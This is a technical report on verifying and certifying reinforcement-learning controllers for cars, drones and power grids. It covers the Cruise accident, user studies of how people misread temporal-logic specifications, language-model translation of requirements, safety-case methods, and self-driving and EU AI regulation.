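3. On a quiet road, a passenger read out the speeds that the policy wanted, and the driver tried to match them.
4. The policy controlled the car's speed on a quiet highway.

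On 6 August 2021, four cars controlled by the policy drove in heavier traffic among seven cars driven by humans. Lichtlé and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee safety in real conditions. The most important safeguard was the drivers in the controlled cars, who were told to switch the controller off whenever they had any doubt about it. All three runs went smoothly, but they total roughly 170 kilometres under the policy's control, which is far too little to estimate an accident rate. Judging by its title, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtle and colleagues, 2025) describes a later repeat of the experiment with 100 vehicles on a highway.

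The policy's main benefit also comes from leaving a larger gap, which lets the car absorb the braking of the vehicle ahead instead of passing it on to the cars behind. In the simulation study, giving the controller to 4 percent of cars raised fuel efficiency by about 15 percent in the most congested scenario, but the road carried 5 percent fewer vehicles.

### Whether the law should be this precise

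Some of the vagueness in traffic law is useful, and a formula removes it by fixing one answer in advance for everybody. Legislators can't foresee every situation, so they write "reasonable care" and leave drivers, and later courts, to decide what was reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe the duty of care as a standard that changes with social norms and becomes clearer as courts decide cases. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts, and industry slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, describe rules like "keep a safe distance" as flexible and dependent on culture.

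A self-driving car will follow at some distance even if nobody writes one down, and the number will then be hidden in the weights of a network or in a constant that an engineer picked. If the rule is a written formula, other people can check and challenge it. A regulator can read that b is 6, ask what happens with worn tyres and demand 4. Sogokon and colleagues point out that the examiner in a driving test already applies a personal interpretation of the Highway Code when watching for violations. A manufacturer's interpretation has a wider effect than an examiner's because it applies to every car that runs the software.

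The reply is convincing for following distances, which a car has to choose every second and which depend on quantities engineers can measure. It is weaker for exceptions, such as Huang and colleagues' example of a driver who briefly exceeds the speed limit to avoid an obstacle, which most people would accept. Robustness measures how far the driver exceeded the limit, but not whether there was a good reason. A rulebook can include the reasons its writers thought of, but in other cases the car will apply the rule as written.

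### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but also hit her, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

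In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its recall notice, it told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the collision detection system had mistaken the impact for one from the side. The car was designed to move out of the way of traffic after a side impact, but in this case it should have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that without a correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

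The rule is a sensible one for most collisions, because a damaged car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. As a formula, it might be

□(collision → ◇pulled over).

The formula has no exception for a person lying in front of the car or underneath it, so a policy could satisfy it on every run, with a correct proof, and still drag someone along the road. The accident is not evidence against formal verification itself, since no verified policy failed. The car applied a rule in a situation that the rule did not fit.

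Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay put after collisions like this one. In the formula, that adds a condition such as "and nobody is under the car". The condition is easy to write, but the car also has to detect whether it holds, and on 2 October its software misjudged the type of collision.

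## An experiment with 62 people: reading a specification correctly

Someone reading Cruise's rule about pulling over after a collision might have caught the mistake before the accident if they had thought of a person lying under the car. Researchers often claim that temporal logic suits this kind of check because every symbol has an exact meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this claim by asking 62 people whether specifications for a simple game guaranteed a win.

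### Thirty questions about capture the flag

Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal methods groups to recruit experts. Thirteen people counted as familiar with formal methods. Siu and colleagues lowered some participants' self-ratings because a few people had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

In the game, a blue team on a grid has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each question showed the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited blue's plans. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

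- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Before starting, participants learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each person then answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. They also rated their confidence.

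The specifications came in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English words and put each condition on its own indented line. The third was a decision tree, which some researchers call inherently interpretable.

### A formula that looks right

To see why the task is hard, suppose that blue starts at home and has 20 moves to bring the flag back without being caught. Blue picks up the flag on reaching it. A reader might well accept this formula:

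□[0,20] ¬caught ∧ ◇[0,20] at flag ∧ ◇[0,20] at home.

Blue has to do everything in the formula, but the formula doesn't specify the order. Blue starts at home, so the last condition is already true at move 0. A plan in which blue walks to the flag and stands there until time runs out satisfies the formula but loses the game.

The obvious repair is to put the return after the flag:

□[0,20] ¬caught ∧ ◇[0,20] (at flag ∧ ◇[0,20] at home).

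This still permits a loss. The inner 20 moves count from the moment blue reaches the flag, so blue may get home as late as move 40. Changing both intervals after ◇ to [0,10] makes the formula valid, although it then excludes a winning plan that takes 12 moves out and 8 back.

All three versions permit many winning plans, so finding one doesn't help a reader tell the versions apart. The reader can see the difference only by looking for a losing plan.

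### Worse than always answering "valid"

On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33 percent. Because half of the specifications were valid, answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 percent.

People leaned towards that answer anyway. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found one. Accepting a bad specification is the more dangerous error for a safety engineer, because the proof will then guarantee the wrong thing. Rejecting a good one wastes time.

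Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 familiar participants. These participants were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the specification had no significant effect either, though the lengths covered a narrow range, from 17 to 49 symbols.

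Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic specifications were interpretable, and found 25. Three cited social science research in support of their approach. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

### How far the result carries over

The 45 percent comes from participants who had brief training, an unfamiliar task, little at stake and no software to help them, so it does not estimate how often safety engineers misjudge a specification. Engineers know their system and can discuss a formula for weeks, but they also work with longer specifications, and their systems operate around things that move.

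The lack of software in the experiment matters less than it seems. A program could have answered every question, because "blue wins" is easy to write as a formula. People have to check real specifications because nobody has a formula for what the stakeholders want. Software can produce runs that a specification permits, but a person still has to judge whether those runs are what the stakeholders want.

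The bias towards "valid" probably generalises better than the percentage does. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier study of students trained in temporal logic. They report that Rick Vinter had also found it among computer scientists who used Z, an older specification language. In Vinter's experiments, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

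In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's accuracy by making them work through examples. In a similar game, 55 people each judged ten specifications, this time as either valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Two of the three groups had to back up each answer by steering the blue player through the grid. They had to produce three winning paths that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing path that satisfied it to answer "invalid".

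| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required, software rejects any that break the specification | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not significant, even though the exercise roughly doubled the time people spent. The rules of the exercise may be part of the reason. A person could prove a specification invalid by drawing one losing path, but drawing three winning paths did not rule out a losing one. People who wrongly called a specification valid had often drawn paths that satisfied it, so they understood the constraints but missed the losing path.

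One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A shield built from a safety game similarly treats the environment as an adversary. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such edge cases, or having software generate them. Their study covers a single session. Unlike the first experiment, it found no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias may depend on how the question is asked.

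### Common misreadings of temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with single formulas. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years they tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The table shows the share of wrong answers in three of their surveys.

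| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing a specification correctly was much harder than reading one, and a proof depends on the specification being written correctly. Here are some common errors, adapted to the car example from the start of this report.

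| Formula | What people wrongly assume | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| (v ≤ 5) 𝒰 passed | The car may crawl along forever without passing | The car must pass at some point |
| (v ≤ 5) 𝒰 passed | The car must speed up once it has passed | Nothing about its speed after that |
| (d < 40) → brake | The car must brake whenever the gap is below 40 metres | The car must brake if the gap is below 40 metres at the first step |
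| ◇□stopped | The first time the car stops, it must stay stopped | The car may stop and start, as long as one stop is final |

About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 made the first of these errors when translating formulas into English. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", as in the third row. If the car starts 60 metres from the stopped vehicle, that formula is true immediately, so a verifier will correctly report that a policy satisfies it even if the policy never brakes.

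Experts make such mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues describe (□red) 𝒰 ¬red, a wrong answer that several students gave, as a formula that no run can satisfy. But any run in which the red light is off at the first step satisfies it, because the left side of "until" has to hold only at steps before the right side becomes true.

### Sentence templates

One remedy is to spare engineers from writing the logical operators themselves. In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), they write each requirement in restricted English, with fixed slots for the condition, component, timing and response. For example, they might write "When the gap is below 40 metres, the car shall, within 0.5 seconds, brake." The tool turns the sentence into a formula and adds the "always" that people tend to forget.

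A small set of templates can cover many specifications. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) examined 130 published specifications in signal temporal logic and sorted them into four basic types. Only 19 had an unusual structure, and 86 percent began with "always".

A template also fixes one reading of each phrase. "When the gap is below 40 metres" could refer to the moment the gap drops below 40 metres or to the whole time it stays there. In Greenman and colleagues' surveys, some people took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must first be off, which is a sensible reading. An engineer who reads a phrase differently from the tool's designers will get a well-formed formula for the wrong requirement.

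### Judging examples instead of formulas

People can often tell whether a particular run is acceptable even if they can't write the rule. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses such judgements to find the formula. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It picks two that differ in meaning, constructs a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula, and often many.

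Suppose a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The program may not have determined whether the user wants this rule or a looser one that only requires a delivery at some later point, so it shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. If the user rejects the run, the program rules out the looser rule.

The program identified all 36 target formulas in the tests when it could compare its current best guess with every remaining formula. After ten initial examples, it needed 6.2 more answers on average, or 2.5 when it showed only runs possible in the given environment. In some tests it started with millions of candidates.

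In these tests, the user was another program that knew the target and never made a mistake. A person who gave one wrong answer would permanently remove the right formula from the list. Given the game experiments, the method is still promising because the software chooses the revealing examples, so people don't have to think of them.

### Translation by language models

In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) let users write requirements in ordinary English. A language model translates each requirement into signal temporal logic, and the system translates the formula back into English for the user to accept or correct. In one example, the requirement was "The projector blackout blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes." The model used ◇ instead of □, so the English version read "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds." After a correction in plain words,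 the model produced the right formula.

They tested seven models on 500 requirements that experts wrote for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. They used a language model in place of the user.

| Model | Correct at first attempt | Correct after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% |

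The content of the feedback matters. When Ye and Yin told the models only that they were wrong and should try again, the stronger ones improved little or not at all. Experts checked 634 of the formulas the system had accepted and found five wrong.

In Ye and Yin's study, real users accepted a formula in 72 percent of 280 sessions, and in 92.5 to 100 percent of sessions with the four strongest models. These rates measure whether people were satisfied with the English version they saw, and a person can be satisfied with a wrong formula. Siu and colleagues' participants also had specifications in English, which did not significantly help them. Their task was harder, though, because they had to work out everything a specification permitted, while Ye and Yin's users only had to compare two descriptions of a requirement.

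*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) replaces the user's feedback with that of language models. It generates four candidate formulas and computes runs that satisfy some of them but not others. Language models then judge which of these runs fit the original sentence, and the system revises the candidates accordingly. On four standard benchmarks, from which the researchers had removed faulty entries, 76 to 94 percent of the final formulas were correct.

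Many of the remaining errors came from ambiguous English. One benchmark sentence is "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there," where AP1 and AP2 are places. It is unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 on its way to AP1. When Saha and colleagues removed 60 such sentences, almost a third of the total, from two of the benchmarks, accuracy rose from 88 to 96 percent on one and from 76 to 100 percent on the other.

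Law is harder to translate. The system also formalised 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words each, and the researchers reviewed 106 of the results. For each formula, a program produced one of the shortest runs that violated it, and reviewers decided whether that run would also break the law. A majority agreed that it would in 89 of the 106 cases (84 percent).

This check can reveal a formula that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient. The section on emergency vehicles requires drivers to pull over "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" and to wait until the vehicle has passed. In simplified notation, the system produced

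□(siren approaching ∧ no officer directing traffic → ◇(stopped at the roadside until it has passed)).

Saha and colleagues present this formula as an example of the system's strengths. But ◇ sets no deadline, so a driver who ignores the siren for an hour and then parks at the roadside still complies. The review covered only runs that violate the formula, so it could not have caught this mistake.

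### A correct translation of the wrong sentence

Even a perfect translator would not have caught the problem with Cruise's rule about pulling over after a collision, because the formula matches the sentence and the sentence was wrong. Ye and Yin distinguish between what a person wants, what the person writes and what the formula means. Their method can also help improve the sentence, because seeing it restated may prompt the user to add a missing time limit or condition. But a faithful restatement of the Cruise rule would not have mentioned a person under the car.

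Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the requirement gap (between what stakeholders want and what they have written down) as closed. That would mean showing that the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that stakeholders would accept. They see three obstacles:

- People know more than they can state. Few would think to write that a car must not drive off with someone underneath it.
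- People change their minds when they see a system at work. A company may realise that it wants a human to approve large refunds only after an AI agent has paid out its first four-figure one.
- Nobody can judge every possible run.

Krentsel and colleagues also consider training a program to predict stakeholders' judgements. They object that many rules fit the same past judgements but give different results for new cases.

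The weakest of these obstacles is that no one can judge every run. Roy and Huang's program needs fewer than 20 answers on average to settle the verdict on infinitely many runs. This works only if the user wants a formula of limited size, built from a given list of conditions, and what the user wants doesn't change. The answers can't confirm these assumptions. If "someone is under the car" isn't on the list, no example will include it, and the program will settle on a rule that ignores it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claims that some wishes are unspoken and that wishes change, and both are hard to deny for a public road.

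The conclusion also gives no reason to think that the gap is large in any particular case. A safety engineer does not need an exact match, since a specification may forbid some acceptable behaviour as long as everything it permits is acceptable. Restricting a car to walking pace on a fenced track makes it much easier to judge whether everything permitted is acceptable, though the judgement would still be uncertain.

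Krentsel and colleagues want developers to keep narrowing the gap. Before deployment, software can search for cases in which two plausible readings of a requirement lead to different behaviour, and ask stakeholders to choose between them. After deployment, the system can refer unfamiliar cases to a person and take only reversible actions until that person answers. This works for refunds, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second can't wait for an answer, and neither braking nor carrying on is reversible. Its designers therefore have to find more of the difficult cases in advance.

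### When stakeholders disagree

In both game experiments, everyone agreed on what counted as winning. Ye and Yin's method likewise assumes a single user, and Roy and Huang's assumes a single teacher. If two people with different wishes take turns answering Roy and Huang's questions, the program may find no formula that fits their answers, or one that neither person wants. If only one of them answers, the result will look consistent because it leaves out the other's wishes.

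Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a strict limit on response time that conflicts with a rule to encrypt every request. They leave the decision to stakeholders, whom they define as the people authorised to judge the system and resolve trade-offs. This works in a company where someone is in charge. It is less helpful for a car, because the pedestrians and residents whom the car affects have usually authorised nobody to speak for them. Krentsel and colleagues also do not say whom the system should ask.

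Formal methods can at least reveal conflicts between requirements. Suppose passengers want an eight-kilometre trip to take at most 10 minutes, while residents along the route want cars to stay below 30 kilometres per hour. At that speed the trip takes 16 minutes, so a solver can prove that no policy satisfies both requirements. It can also calculate that the passengers' limit requires an average of 48 kilometres per hour. People still have to decide whether to slow the passengers down or let cars drive faster past the residents' homes, and the decision will tend to favour whoever is present when the specification is written.

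## Safety cases and regulation: what a proof counts for

After a verifier has proved that a policy meets an agreed specification, somebody still has to decide whether the system may go into service. Engineers often support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks a broad claim, such as "this vehicle is safe enough for this warehouse", into narrower claims until evidence supports each one. That evidence can be a formal proof, a test result, a measurement or an expert's judgement.

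*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for building the part of a safety case about a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its six stages cover scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

### One requirement, from hazard to evidence

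Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. The policy reads 48 range measurements and sets the speed of each wheel. The battery lasts 250 time steps. The engineers wrote three requirements:

| Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The battery runs out on the way | The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left on at least 60% of missions |
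| The goods suffer damage in an unsafe zone | The vehicle is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps |
| Staff take risks to recover a damaged vehicle | The vehicle hits the obstacle on at most 10% of missions |

The second requirement came from a HAZOP, a structured review in which specialists ask how each part of an operation could deviate from the plan. The specialists judged that about 20 steps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, could put the goods at substantial risk. The requirement leaves out this adding up, so on one reading a vehicle that makes five visits of 19 steps each complies, although its goods spend 95 steps in unsafe zones.

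The next stage translates requirements on the vehicle into requirements on the policy. Here the policy controls both wheels, so the engineers kept the requirement unchanged. If the policy had only steered, they would have needed to work out how much of the 20 steps depended on steering.

The developers then gathered evidence from their own tests. A separate verification team gathered evidence by following a plan that the developers had not seen, so the developers could not tune the policy to it.

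| | Developers' test | Verification team's test | Starts close to the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated missions | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal in time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the evidence for it consists only of averages. An average of 17.5 could mean that 83 percent of missions spend 21 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spend none. To test the requirement, the team could add a counter to the model that records the steps spent in unsafe zones, then compute the probability that it exceeds 20. Someone would also have to choose an acceptable probability, because the requirement doesn't include one.

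Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy fails the first two requirements when it starts close to the obstacle, and they advise returning to the data stage. The failure on the first requirement is uncertain, because a policy with a true success rate of 60 percent could easily score 57.6 percent over 250 missions. It is also unclear whether the 60 percent has to hold for each kind of start or only on average across all starts.

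### Where a proof would enter

The last column of the table looks like the formal part of the argument. The verification team built a Markov chain whose states record the energy left, the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether the vehicle is inside a zone, has crashed or has arrived. They took the transition probabilities from 5,000 simulated missions and passed the chain to the model checker PRISM.

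PRISM's calculation is correct for this chain, but it adds no evidence to the 5,000 missions. Suppose 40 of 100 missions pass through state A, and 30 of those reach the goal. The other 60 pass through state B, and 30 of those reach it. The chain gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60 percent, which is the share of missions that succeeded. The two numbers are always equal if the probabilities are observed frequencies and every mission runs to its end. Gross and Spieker's model checking of trained policies differs because its transition probabilities come from a known model and the network.

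The 60.4 percent is therefore a test result with a margin of error. With 5,000 missions, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 59.3 percent, just below the requirement.

The published formulas also contain errors that a reviewer would have to catch. The paper assigns code 2 to a collision and code 3 to reaching the goal, then checks that code 2 has a probability of at least 60 percent, which, taken literally, requires the vehicle to crash on most missions. The printed reward also subtracts a negative cost, so a collision would earn 10 points. The results make sense only if the software did not contain these errors.

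A real proof would use closed-loop verification to show, for instance, that no start in a given region leads to a collision, and would replace the collision counts for that region. This policy does collide, so the proof would fail until the developers retrained it or added a shield, an option Imrie and colleagues mention. The 48 range readings would also be a problem, since the proofs for the model racing car stopped at about 40 rays.

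Even a successful proof would support only some of the claims in the safety case.

| Claim | Present support | Could a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle avoids the obstacle | Simulated missions | Yes, within the model |
| It spends at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | Averages over simulated missions | Yes, within the model |
| The simulator matches the real vehicle | Assumed in this example | No, this takes measurements |
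| Goods are at risk after about 20 steps | The specialists' review | No |
| Collisions on up to 10% of missions are acceptable | Judgement | No |

The last claim needs especially close scrutiny because a fleet that runs 1,000 missions a week could comply and still send staff out to recover up to 100 vehicles a week.

### Looking for hazards before writing properties

Both a proof and a test plan need a requirement. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for missing requirements. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then asks what would happen if the system omitted each control action, took it at the wrong moment, took it when it wasn't needed,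 or stopped it too soon.

In a conventional drone, separate modules plan the route and avoid obstacles, so an analyst can examine each one separately. A policy trained end to end has no such modules. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases (flying to the forest, avoiding trees, landing) and test the policy on each phase separately, varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays.

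They tried this on a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The table shows how often it got past a single tree.

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent. Most failures occurred because the drone avoided the tree too weakly or, in wind, either too weakly or too strongly. Finding this out did not require a formula about wind. If an engineer had gone straight to a proof and modelled the air as still, the proof might have been correct even though the drone would crash in a breeze.

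Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, if obstacles keep the same size as in training. Their evidence is too thin for that. The analysis used 20 runs per scenario, and even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. The drone also came closer to the tree than 0.25 metres in still air, which breaks one of the constraints that the analysis started from. (An earlier slide deck, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, describes the separation in still air as maintained.)

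According to the paper, the method gives no formal guarantee and can miss rare cases. An engineer could still use it to improve a proof by adding wind of up to 4.5 metres per second to the environment model and then trying to verify □(distance ≥ 0.25 m). The paper lists combining the method with formal verification as future work.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a set of 17 questions for project teams, developed mainly with small drones in mind. The questions include whether the system can detect situations unlike those in its training and whether a human overseer sees the factors that matter for safety. The team has to support each answer with evidence. The researchers chose questions because an ordinary safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe, which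 can encourage people to collect only evidence that supports the claim. The capture-the-flag experiment pointed to a similar bias.

Three experts, two of them co-authors, each answered the questions for their own project. The first, working on drones that keep their distance from each other, planned to measure how far each observation lies from the training data. The second, working on drone routes and batteries, wrote "I don't have a complete answer for this" but assumed that the drone would already have some anomaly detection. Both answers get a tick in the published table. The third, working on ground vehicles, said that only the people training the system would oversee it.

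The questions exposed gaps in the plans, but the study did not test any policy, and the framework has no step for checking whether an answer is true. Of the three methods, only AMLAS-RL has a stage that explicitly calls for formal methods where feasible, and its worked example contains no proof about the policy itself.

### Rules for self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of May 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not mention formal proof. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full authorisation system running in the second half of 2027.

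The United Nations' draft rules set a similar standard. They require a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Countries voted for the rules in June 2026, and a notification dated 30 July gives governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The rules were not yet in force in early December, but they will become UN Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. A vehicle approved in one participating country can then be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A parallel regulation covers countries outside that agreement, including the United States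 and China.

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. They must also show that their simulators are credible, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles on the road. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules rely on these duties more than on strict tests with a pass mark.

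The official summary of the parallel regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lists virtual, track and road testing as the means of validation and does not mention formal proof. A safety case can contain any relevant evidence, so a manufacturer could presumably include a proof. An assessor would then have to judge the environment model as well as the mathematics, much as the rules already require for simulators.

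Compliance with the current human-driver standard is hard to prove because the standard doesn't define the driver. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Manufacturers could use different approaches, including comparison with a reference driver.

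A reference driver would give a verifier a concrete requirement to check. Suppose the driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 15 metres before the driver brakes and about 33.3 metres more before it stops. The specification could then require the policy to avoid every stationary obstacle that appears at least 48.3 metres ahead. It would require nothing for closer obstacles, and somebody would still have to justify the 0.75 seconds, as with the formalised traffic rules.

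### Electricity and aviation in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, as Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* explains. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

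The same regulation changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A learned frequency controller would probably count, since its failure could contribute to a blackout. A policy that reroutes power to save money is harder to classify, because its developer could call it optimisation, but a bad switching action can overload lines.

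A proof might affect the classification. If a verified shield blocks every dangerous action, the developer could argue that a failure of the policy no longer endangers anyone and that only the shield is a safety component. The regulation does not address this argument. A regulator would have good reason to ask about the shield's model first, because in the Iberian blackout generators behaved differently from what the grid operator's calculations assumed.

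The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. It neither requires nor mentions formal proof. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Until the rest are published, a grid company can't know how much a proof will count towards compliance.

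Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, since 27 July 2026, EU aviation law has required the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Formal proof is more established in this industry than in the others. Since 2011, the industry standard DO-333 has allowed formal analysis to replace some tests of conventional aircraft software. DO-333 was not written for neural networks, though, and a proof about a network's code would not show that the network gives good advice.

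### When the policy or its surroundings change

How much work has to be redone depends on whether the policy, the environment or the requirements change.

| Change | Proofs that still hold | What has to be redone |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the policy | Shields, and stability proofs that depend only on the controller's shape | Proofs and certificates for the old network, and all tests of it |
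| Conditions leave the environment model | None for the new conditions | The model and every proof that relies on it, including those for shields |
| Stakeholders add a requirement | Proofs of the old requirements | A proof of the new one, and a check that the requirements are compatible |

Retraining to fix one fault can introduce another. Adding wind to the drone's training raised its success rate from 55 to 95 percent, according to the slides by Senczyszyn and colleagues. The slides include no new results for still air, so we can't be certain that the retrained drone still achieves its earlier 100 percent there.

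A change in conditions is easier to miss because nobody has touched the software. For example, the delivery vehicle's battery might last only 200 steps instead of 250 as it ages. Successful missions took only 89 steps on average, but the shorter battery life could still matter because the vehicle met its 60 percent target by just 0.4 percentage points. It would miss the target if more than about one successful mission in 150 took longer than 200 steps. The safety case therefore needs to name the assumed conditions that can change over time, and somebody has to measure them. For the drone, that means checking the wind before and during each flight.

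Under the UN rules, the manufacturer is mainly responsible for this work and has to keep its safety management system running and monitor vehicles after they are sold. Under the AI Act, the system's provider is responsible. A grid operator that buys a policy and substantially modifies it becomes the new provider and takes over the duties. The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. To redo a proof, the operator would need at least the network's weights, the specification and the environment model. The amendment does not list these, so a careful buyer would write them into the contract.

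The transition rules may discourage retraining. A high-risk system already in service when the new duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore avoid the new duties by not retraining an older policy, even after finding a fault that retraining would fix.
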